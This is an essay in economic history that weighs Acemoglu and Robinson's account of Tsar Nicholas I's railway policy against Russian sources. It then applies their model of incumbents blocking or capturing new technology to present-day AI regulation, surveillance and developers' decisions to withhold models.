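In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson tell much the same story about Russia as about Austria. They write that the Decembrist revolt left Nicholas I afraid of revolution, which he swore to keep out of Russia as long as he lived. Egor Kankrin, his finance minister until 1844, turned down railway bids and complained that railways encouraged "unnecessary travel". Count Pyotr Kleinmichel, who took over the transport administration in 1842, discouraged railway building and after 1849 censored newspaper discussion of it. A law of 1849 also limited factories in Moscow. In their account, the government changed its mind about railways only after Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56.

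Several of these facts are right, and the factory law is strong evidence for the theory. But Nicholas wanted railways. In 1842 he ordered a line from St Petersburg to Moscow against the advice of most of his ministers, and Kleinmichel built it for him.

Acemoglu and Robinson were also wrong to write, in their 2002 paper, that Russia built only one railway line during his reign. It built at least three:

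| Line | Completed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg to Tsarskoe Selo and Pavlovsk | 1838 | 27 km |
| Warsaw to the Austrian border (the Warsaw–Vienna line) | 1848 | 309 km |
| St Petersburg to Moscow | 1851 | 649 km |

The Warsaw line ran through the Kingdom of Poland, which Nicholas also ruled. Without it the count is two.

In 1855 Russia was still far behind, with 1,004 kilometres of railway against 4,536 in France, 7,540 in Germany and 12,914 in England, according to the historian Sergei Nefedov (2022, in *Economic Policy and Railway Construction under Alexander II*). These figures raise the question of why a tsar who wanted railways ended up with so few.

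### Nicholas and the bidders

Franz Anton Gerstner, who had resigned from the Budweis railway, arrived in St Petersburg in August 1834. The following January he sent Nicholas a plan for railways linking the capital with Moscow, the Volga and a southern port. His terms, which Kolpakov (2021) lists in *Polemics of the 1830–1840s on Railway Transport Role*, were the sole right for twenty years to build railways anywhere in the empire, free state land, the power to choose routes and set tariffs, and permanent ownership of whatever he built.

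Count Karl Toll, Kleinmichel's predecessor, told the tsar that his department had already rejected railways because of the climate and the country's long waterways, but Nicholas kept the question open. A committee of ministers and generals refused Gerstner his monopoly, as most governments would have. Nicholas then wrote on the proposal that he was convinced, "as before", of the value of railways but doubted that Gerstner could raise the money (Levin 2021, *The First Main Line in Russia*). He allowed a short trial line to the palaces at Tsarskoe Selo and Pavlovsk, and it opened in October 1837.

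The evidence better supports Acemoglu and Robinson on the bids that followed. The government rejected several proposals for a line between St Petersburg and Moscow in 1837–39, as Haywood (1978) notes in *The "Ruler Legend"*. The most serious offer came from Leipzig bankers who had built the railway to Dresden. They expected to carry 200,000 passengers and about 390,000 tonnes of goods a year, six times the freight that the Austrian promoters had forecast for their northern railway. They wanted the state to guarantee shareholders a 4 per cent return.

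Nicholas appointed a committee to study the bankers' plan. He had also sent two engineers, Pavel Melnikov and Nikolai Kraft, to the United States for a year, and they came home in 1840 strongly in favour of railways. The Committee of Ministers still voted by a large majority that a Moscow line was impossible and inexpedient. Early in 1842 Nicholas overruled it and decided that the state would pay for the line and own it. He put the project under a special committee headed by his 23-year-old heir, Alexander.

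Nicholas's decree said that the line should stay permanently in the government's hands. He blocked private companies from building the railway and then built it himself. This is closer to capture than to blocking. Capture means adopting a technology, or shaping its rules, so that its gains and power go to the incumbent.

Nicholas I assigned the first surveys and estimates to a commission under Count Alexander Benckendorff, the head of his political police. This suggests that he did not see railways mainly as a way for revolution to spread, since the man responsible for preventing revolution would then have been an odd choice to plan one. A less likely reading is that he saw a danger in the railway and wanted a policeman to manage it.

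Richard Mowbray Haywood, the American historian who wrote the 1978 article, spent years researching the railway in Russian archives. He concluded that the initiative came from Nicholas's government, with the tsar "in the forefront", and that the rest of Russian society was much less interested. His son Charles quotes this conclusion at length in a 2025 review of Haywood's *Russia Enters the Railway Age, 1842–1855* for The Worthy House. Charles is plainly sympathetic to the tsar, and one railway is weak evidence that a whole government welcomed industry. Still, Haywood's account of who pushed for the railway agrees with Kolpakov's and Levin's.

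The line cost about 90 million roubles, more than any Russian construction project since Peter the Great built St Petersburg. Tens of thousands of labourers, many of them serfs, moved the earth each summer with shovels and wheelbarrows. Kleinmichel persuaded American locomotive builders to open a factory in Russia, and its engines worked well. After 1846 bad harvests, epidemics and military spending left the treasury short of money, and contractors underpaid their men, some of whom protested. The railway opened in November 1851, three years late, and it opened then only because Nicholas insisted on the date.

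Kleinmichel may well have discouraged other people's railways, as Acemoglu and Robinson say, but he also spent nine years building the largest one in the empire. They mention that railway without connecting it to him.

### The ministers' case

In 1835 Kankrin objected that a railway from St Petersburg to Kazan was "several centuries premature". He argued that Russia mined little coal, so steam engines would burn up its forests. An army would need a huge number of wagons, which would stand idle in peacetime. Peasants would lose the money they earned by carting goods, and this could cause unrest. Toll and other ministers later added that water transport was cheaper, and that a country with one harvest a year did not need its grain delivered quickly.

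Some of the ministers' objections proved sound. For many years the Moscow line barely covered its costs and the interest on its debt. Even Benckendorff's commission, which favoured the line, expected most cheap, bulky goods to keep travelling by water. Kankrin also had reason to worry about debt, since the state had borrowed 42 million gulden abroad for its war with Turkey in 1828 and another 40 million because of the Polish revolt. The Warsaw–Vienna line then gave him a fair argument against private companies, because a private company began it and the state had to finish it.

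His military objection was badly wrong. The railway cut a unit's journey between St Petersburg and Moscow from more than four weeks on foot to between 48 and 62 hours.

Nefedov (2021), in *On the formation of the phenomenon of the economic lag of Russia*, argues that the ministers' larger mistake was to compare waterways with the railways of the time, without seeing how far the cost of rail transport could fall. He also blames them for keeping out private capital, which he thinks condemned Russia to fall behind. France had compromised by letting private companies build railways under state control. Nefedov looked for evidence that the nobility's opposition or cheap serf labour had held industry back, but found none.

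He attributes the ban on private capital to the treasury's reliance on bank deposits. Russian landowners kept their savings in state banks, which paid 4 per cent, and the treasury quietly borrowed from those banks to cover its deficits, mostly for the army. A landowner who bought railway shares would have withdrawn money that the government was counting on. Zapariy (2025), reviewing Nefedov's book *How Russia Became a Backward Country*, reports that the banks held 773 million roubles in 1852, more than all the banks in London, and that by the eve of the Crimean War the treasury owed them roughly 290 million, enough to build the Moscow railway three times over.

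If Nefedov is right, the Russian government did block railways, but to protect a source of cheap loans. Its motive would then be fear of losing income, and Acemoglu and Robinson think a secure government could have avoided that loss by letting the companies build and then taxing them. Perhaps Kankrin should have seen this, but the loans were available immediately, while any tax on railway profits was years away and, by his own estimates, might never come.

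The evidence that ministers feared mobility itself is weaker. It rests largely on Kankrin's remark about travel, which Acemoglu and Robinson give in two versions. In their 2002 paper, he says that useless travel was "fostering the restless spirit of our age", which sounds political. In their book, he says that unnecessary travel is "entirely typical of our time", which sounds more like a personal grumble. The interior minister, Lev Perovsky, did worry about supervising so many passengers, and he planned to watch people on the trains, like the Austrian officials who checked passengers' papers. He wanted the line to pass through Novgorod partly because the town would make a good headquarters for his railway police.

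### Where the book is right

The factory law is much better evidence of political fear. After the revolutions of 1848, Moscow's military governor, Arseny Zakrevsky, warned Nicholas that the government must not let "homeless and dissolute people" gather, because they would join any movement that came along. His advice went to the ministers, and the law followed in 1849. It banned new cotton and wool spinning mills and new iron foundries in Moscow, and made other manufacturers ask the governor's permission to open a factory. Zakrevsky stated the motive in writing, at the time, to the ruler who then acted on it. Nobody has found comparable evidence for Francis I's refusal of the northern railway.

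Like Francis's factory ban, the law applied to only one city, Moscow, and Nicholas was building a railway there when he approved it. He seems to have feared a crowd of factory workers in Moscow much more than he feared trains. Acemoglu and Robinson treat hostility to factories and to railways as a single policy, but the Russian evidence is far stronger for hostility to factories.

They are also right that the state starved industry of credit. Kankrin blocked a plan for a bank that would lend to industry and revived one that lent to landowners, who had to put up their serfs as security. Nefedov quotes a later finance minister, Mikhail Reutern, who wrote in 1866 that less than 30 million of about a billion roubles in savings had gone to trade and industry. Reutern thought that if the government and the landowners had put even half of what they borrowed to productive use, railways would have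 covered Russia.

The censorship is harder to interpret. A government that stops newspapers from discussing railways may want to prevent demands for more of them, or to hide delays, overspending and unpaid workers, all of which the Moscow line had by 1849. Haywood found that officials tightly controlled information about public works in general, partly from habit and partly because they wanted only good news to appear. Whatever the motive, censorship made it harder to argue for a different railway policy.

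Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that Kankrin banned several industrial exhibitions looks wrong. Russia held its first national exhibition of manufactures in St Petersburg in 1829, six years after he became finance minister. His ministry organised it, and others followed while he was in office. He may have cancelled a particular exhibition, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't name one. They also quote a speech that Nicholas gave to manufacturers at an exhibition in Moscow, in which he warned that neglected workers would become a class "as miserable as they are dangerous for their masters". His fear was real, but he was asking factory owners to look after their workers and supervise their morals, which assumes that the factories would stay open.

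Russian scholars have made broader complaints about the book. Arslanov (2016), in *Geography, Institutions and the Roots of Global Inequality*, finds a systematic bias in how the book interprets its historical cases. Kapeliushnikov (2019), in *Contra Pan-institutionalism*, says that the book reduces economic history to a single cause, and that economists have welcomed this approach while economic historians have mostly rejected it. The book's treatment of Kleinmichel and the exhibitions gives both criticisms some support. Zapariy's complaint that Acemoglu and Robinson never explain how Russia's elites resisted industry is unfair, because they describe the factory law, the banks and the censorship in some detail.

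### Were railways dangerous?

Even a ruler who worried only about revolution would have had a good reason to build railways. Acemoglu and Robinson's point about troops having to be spread thinly becomes an argument for railways, because a railway lets a ruler keep troops in one place and send them wherever they are needed. In the model, this lowers γ. If the military advantage is large enough, the railway makes the ruler safer, and he has no political reason to refuse it. Some of the Russian troops who fought the Hungarians in 1849 travelled by rail from Poland into Moravia.

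Railways did eventually help bring about a revolution. In October 1905 a strike by railway workers around Moscow spread along the network within days and grew into a general strike. Nicholas II, great-grandson of Nicholas I, had to promise an elected parliament. Acemoglu and Robinson see the 1905 revolution as the result of the industrialisation that earlier tsars had feared, and they have a point. Railways had created a large workforce that could bring the whole country to a halt, which no group of Russian workers could have done in 1842.

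But when Moscow rose in revolt that December, strikers failed to close the line from St Petersburg, and the government used it to send in a Guards regiment, which crushed the rising. The railway that Nicholas I had built helped his great-grandson, Nicholas II, keep the throne for another eleven years.

So the fear had some basis, but the danger took more than half a century to arrive, and the lack of railways hurt the dynasty much sooner. A ruler in 1842 probably had little reason to give that danger much weight against the immediate advantage of moving troops in two or three days.

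### After the Crimean War

When the British and French landed in the Crimea in 1854, no railway ran south from Moscow. Nicholas had expected to fight in Poland. He died in 1855 with the war going badly, and his son Alexander II made peace the next year.

The timing of Russia's railway expansion fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about foreign threats. By the end of 1856 Alexander's government had granted a concession for four long lines to the Main Company of Russian Railways, a new company led by the French bankers Émile and Isaac Pereire. One line was to run from Moscow to Feodosia, in the Crimea.

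However, Alexander was already interested in railways before the defeat, since he had headed the committee for the Moscow line fourteen years earlier. His father had also wanted a network reaching the Black Sea, the Baltic and Prussia. The defeat's main effect was that the government now let private and foreign companies build railways, after Kankrin and his colleagues had kept them out.

Nefedov doubts that defence was the main reason even for this. He thinks Alexander's government wanted railways to carry grain to the ports, where landowners could sell it at world prices. One official wrote that people in the southern grain provinces were waiting for railways with feverish impatience. This counts against the idea that landowners stood to lose income, since an estate with a railway to a port would have earned more.

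France also pressed for the concession. Napoleon III had been more lenient than Britain or Austria at the peace talks, and his envoy personally urged Alexander to support the Pereires' company and to stop taxing imported iron and railway equipment. Nefedov suspects that the Russian negotiator had promised the concession in return for French goodwill, though he relies on memoirs and second-hand remarks. If he is right, Russia was responding less to the threat of another invasion than to pressure from France, which had just defeated it in war.

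The programme went badly. The company could not sell its shares in western Europe, and when it tried to sell them in Russia, the rouble fell. Nefedov estimates that the failure delayed the grain railways by ten years. The government had cut import duties sharply in 1857, so the company bought its rails abroad, where they cost 86 kopecks a pood (16 kilograms), against 1 rouble 50 kopecks for Russian ones. Its foreign rail orders equalled more than four-fifths of Russia's iron output in 1861.

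Nefedov's figures for pig iron, in millions of tonnes, show how little Russian heavy industry gained at first:

| | 1845 | 1855 | 1865 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 2.70 |
| France | 0.44 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| Russia | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Russian iron output grew by about 40 per cent in the last ten years of Nicholas's reign and by about 10 per cent in the ten years after it, which is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that industry grew rapidly once the political barriers fell. Part of the slowdown probably came from the freeing of the serfs in 1861, which disrupted ironworks in the Urals that had depended on forced labour. Russia industrialised quickly later in the century, but by then so much else had changed that the end of Nicholas's railway policy can explain only a little of that growth.

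From 1866 the government granted concessions much more freely and guaranteed investors a return of about 5 per cent. Builders bribed officials to get the contracts, inflated their estimates and kept what they saved by building cheaply. Defeat in the Crimean War had changed Russian policy within a year, but railways were still as hard to pay for. Trains did not reach Sevastopol, the port whose fall had decided the war, until 1875.

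## Would today's incumbents stall AI or take control of it?

Several economists have applied the ideas behind *Why Nations Fail* to AI, but none seems to have used Francis's and Nicholas's resistance to railways as a detailed precedent. Any lesson for AI from that resistance is therefore an inference. The people closest to the theory mostly worry about something other than incumbents blocking AI.

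Acemoglu is more concerned about incumbents taking control of AI than stalling it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that he thinks the biggest AI companies fit his idea of an extractive institution almost perfectly, because a few owners control them, they influence their own regulation, and they profit by extracting people's data and attention.

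The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey comes closer to the blocking thesis. In Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, he argues that progress can reverse when entrenched institutions block new ideas. In Science|Business' *US and China risk technological stagnation*, he blames the risk of stagnation on a technology oligopoly in the United States and government control in China.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize, partly for work on how innovation keeps going. The prize summary, quoted in Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025), credits him with showing that established groups resist new technology when they feel their privileges are threatened. But in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) mostly listed populism, nationalism and technophobia as present dangers, and he called AI a fabulous research assistant.

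Other writers have used related historical examples. The SAIS Observer's *A Historic View of How Frontier Technologies Disrupt Societies* (2025) retells Elizabeth I's refusal of the knitting frame. Wooldridge's *AI’s Future May Be Written in Railroads’ Past* (2025) compares the AI boom with the railway boom, which has little to do with why a ruler would refuse a railway.

### A very large gain

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Suppose it raises output by half (α = 1.5), with γ still at 2 and μ at 0.25. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, adopting is then worth 1.125 to the ruler and blocking is worth 0.5, so he adopts. He has a 75 per cent chance of staying in power if he adopts and a 50 per cent chance if he refuses, because his subjects would give up so much by keeping a ruler who refused.

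This ruler would adopt AI even if it removed far more of his protection. Blocking is worth at most 1, which is what he gets if he is certain to stay in power and earns nothing extra. If a technology doubles output, any ruler with at least an even chance of surviving its adoption will adopt it.

Political rents can reverse this result, but only if AI is also very dangerous to him. If γ were 4, blocking would make him certain to stay in power, and he would block once his rents were worth more than half of his taxes.

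The prediction also depends on how much people expect to gain from AI. In June 2026 Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that AI would profitably automate only about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term, adding 1 or 1.5 per cent to GDP. With α at 1.015, blocking is worth 0.985 to the ruler and adopting is worth 0.76, so Acemoglu's model, given his forecast, predicts that this ruler would block AI. The ruler would adopt it if the expected gain were above about 14 per cent. By August, Acemoglu had told Fortune (2026) that frontier models were making genuine advances in coding, science and mathematics, which makes his June figure look low.

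A large gain that arrives in small steps might also meet resistance. Four improvements of 10 per cent together raise output by 46 per cent, but the ruler at μ = 0.25 would refuse each one if he decided on it separately. I think this is the most likely way that AI would be blocked in the model, since new AI products mostly arrive one at a time and few look as large as an industrial revolution.

Foreign rivalry pushes rulers towards adoption. Acemoglu and Robinson note that even imperial China tried to modernise after Britain defeated it in the Opium War of 1842. Trade can have the same effect as war. McKinsey's interview *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption* attributes Britain's early mechanisation to high wages and its rulers' fear of losing export markets. The United States and China are now competing over AI. Acemoglu would like them to cooperate but concedes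 that the political climate makes this nearly impossible. Mokyr says competition between nations has helped innovation, but he calls it a knife-edge and gives the outbreak of war in August 1914 as an example of how it can end.

### When the technology protects the ruler

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that γ is never below 1, meaning that a new technology never makes a ruler harder to remove, but AI might. If γ is 0.5, adopting AI doubles his protection. With a gain of 10 per cent and μ at 0.25, adopting is worth 0.825 to him and blocking is worth 0.525. Whenever γ is 1 or less, blocking lowers both his chance of staying in power and his revenue, so he never blocks.

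This extension also means that society no longer always gains from adoption, as it does in the original model. For example, if the gain is 10 per cent, μ is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, a ruler who adopts the technology cannot be removed, and output rises to 1.1. If he refuses, the citizens have an even chance of replacing him with somebody who adopts it and may also govern better, and expected output is 1.125. The ruler still chooses to adopt, which leaves the country slightly worse off than if he had blocked the technology, because it can no longer remove a bad ruler.

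The best evidence that AI can protect a ruler comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. The effect was larger, about 0.35 to 0.38, when the researchers used only the variation in unrest that local weather helped to predict. This makes it more likely that unrest caused the purchases.

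In the same study, weather that tends to bring out protesters brought out fewer where the security agencies already had more AI. An extra standard deviation of past AI purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, or by about half where the agencies had also bought cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference.

The companies gained too. Two years after winning its first security contract in a restive area, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49 per cent. Some of these products were for commercial customers. Like Shchukin's landowner, the government gave capitalists a reason to support it, although it did so by buying surveillance rather than building railways.

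The evidence that AI reduced unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led prefectures to buy AI. The reduction is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the simplest version of the test, and the prefectures chose how much AI to buy. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

*The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a later University of Georgia paper by L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, gives reasons to expect surveillance to protect governments less. A government has to decide how suspicious somebody must look before the police act. If it sets the bar low, it punishes and angers many innocent people, and if it sets the bar high, it misses real opponents. In a city of ten million people with a thousand organisers, a system that catches 90 per cent of the organisers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would find 900 organisers and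 flag about 100,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite China's zero-COVID policy, under which broad monitoring led to widespread unrest. But a surveillance system can create new grievances and still reduce unrest overall, so their argument doesn't overturn the Chinese results.

Much of the protection that face-matching gives incumbents may come from what people believe about it. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) argues that face-matching stops protests before they form, because organisers know the police have already seen them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this partly a bluff. If they are right, face-matching should deter protest less as people learn how often it is wrong.

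A ruler can accept some uses of AI and refuse others. Facial recognition may protect him, and other uses may threaten him. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that revolutions have followed wherever 30 or 40 per cent of new graduates could not find work. A ruler who believed this might buy surveillance systems and slow the automation of office jobs. Nicholas made a similar choice when he built a railway to Moscow and restricted factories in the city.

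In the longer run, rulers might need their subjects less. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states invest in schools and health because they tax people's work and need soldiers and officials. If AI does that work, Drago and Laine expect governments to behave more like oil states, which can neglect their people and still collect revenue. But oil states vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, yet by 2010 child mortality was 9 per thousand births in Oman, while infant mortality was 109 per thousand in Equatorial Guinea.

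*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) doubts that today's incumbents could hold on to AI for long. When industrialisation began, Europe's aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, which left them ideally placed to capture the new industries, but they still lost power. This is a good reason not to assume that incumbents would succeed in capturing AI. But the aristocrats lost partly because industry needed managers, engineers and millions of workers, who could then make demands. If AI can replace most of those people, the precedent is much weaker.

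### A government, a profession and the developers

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. An executive order that month also called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

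The government clearly had the power to block these models, but it held them back for only 19 days. It is less clear what the government would lose by allowing them. Officials may have feared that a rival country would use the models, or that voters would blame them for an accident, but an American president has less reason than Nicholas to fear a coup. The arrangement looks more like Austria's system of privileges than Francis's refusal, since a company may go ahead once the state is satisfied. The government also gets access to the models before the public does.

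Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI systems to the large, expensive IBM mainframes of the 1960s. It notes that AI is becoming part of military systems while closed models, which developers don't let others download, face more restrictions. If both trends continue, the government would use more AI while restricting it for others.

Licensed professions have less power of their own. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work and other support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions. The state's licensing department said the law would protect patients and the jobs of thousands of providers.

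The therapists stood to lose income, which makes them economic losers in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, and they needed the legislature to act for them. Legislatures don't always side with such groups. Britain's Parliament suppressed the craftsmen's opposition to machines once the elite wanted mechanisation, according to the McKinsey interview. The Illinois law both restricts AI and reserves some uses of it for therapists, who can use it to work faster, while a company can't use it to replace them.

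A state can weaken a profession's monopoly as well as defend it. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) sets out the conditions. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and after that they check only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

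AI developers can withhold their own models without anyone's permission. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Both companies already had models far more powerful than their public ones. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

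A developer that did this would give up the income from selling access, but it could use the model for its own research and products while its customers and competitors went without. This would be a stricter form of capture than Nicholas's, because he kept the Moscow railway under state ownership but let the public ride it. But a developer can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar model, so its advantage might not last unless the government also restricted the competitor. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for capital has made technology companies more interested in influencing regulation.

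### Protecting the public or protecting power

People who want to limit AI can fairly object that Francis and Nicholas are a misleading comparison, because AI may be much more dangerous than railways. Carvalho (2025) writes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI differs from earlier automation in that it can do cognitive work, spread across the world quickly and affect national security. Railways turned out to be worth having, but that is weak evidence that AI will be.

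Some of the warnings also come from people with a financial reason to keep quiet. According to Axios, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. It is as if Riepl had asked Francis to refuse the railway Riepl himself had proposed. I think this is the best reason not to treat every limit on AI as an incumbent's attempt to protect itself.

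Incumbents have cited the public's welfare for centuries. Elizabeth I spoke of her poor subjects, and Kankrin spoke of the peasants who would lose their income from carting. The Times (2025) calls such arguments about automation a "modern red flag", after the British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of steam-powered road vehicles with a flag. It complains that people notice every freak accident and overlook the lives that safer vehicles would save. Mises Wire, a free-market advocacy publication, adds that regulation can preserve existing arrangements for decades. Both arguments are reasonable for technologies that are safe on the whole, but people disagree about whether advanced AI is safe.

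An incumbent may also have both motives, and the Illinois announcement stated both. So it is more useful to ask which motive explains the details of a restriction.

Private documents written before the decision, like Zakrevsky's warning to Nicholas, are the best evidence. For AI, the equivalent would be internal memos, test results and lobbying records. The Information reported in November 2026 that the US administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't yet check this evidence.

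Exemptions are another clue to a rule's purpose. If a model is dangerous because developers can't control it, a rule that stops its sale but lets the developer run it freely leaves much of the danger. If the danger is that criminals would misuse the model, the same rule makes more sense. A government that restricts chatbots people could use to organise protests, but exempts error-prone facial recognition for its police, is probably protecting itself.

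A restriction meant to prevent harm should also loosen when the evidence improves. Utah's rules do this by shrinking the doctors' role as the AI treats more patients. It would be a bad sign if a profession kept asking for new evidence after a system had passed every test the profession had agreed to.

The timing of a decision can help reveal its motive when the documents stay secret. Beraja and colleagues could not observe Chinese officials' motives directly, but they found that purchases jumped in the quarter after unrest and then fell back. Researchers could likewise check whether limits on AI tend to follow accidents and failed safety tests or the arrival of a new competitor.
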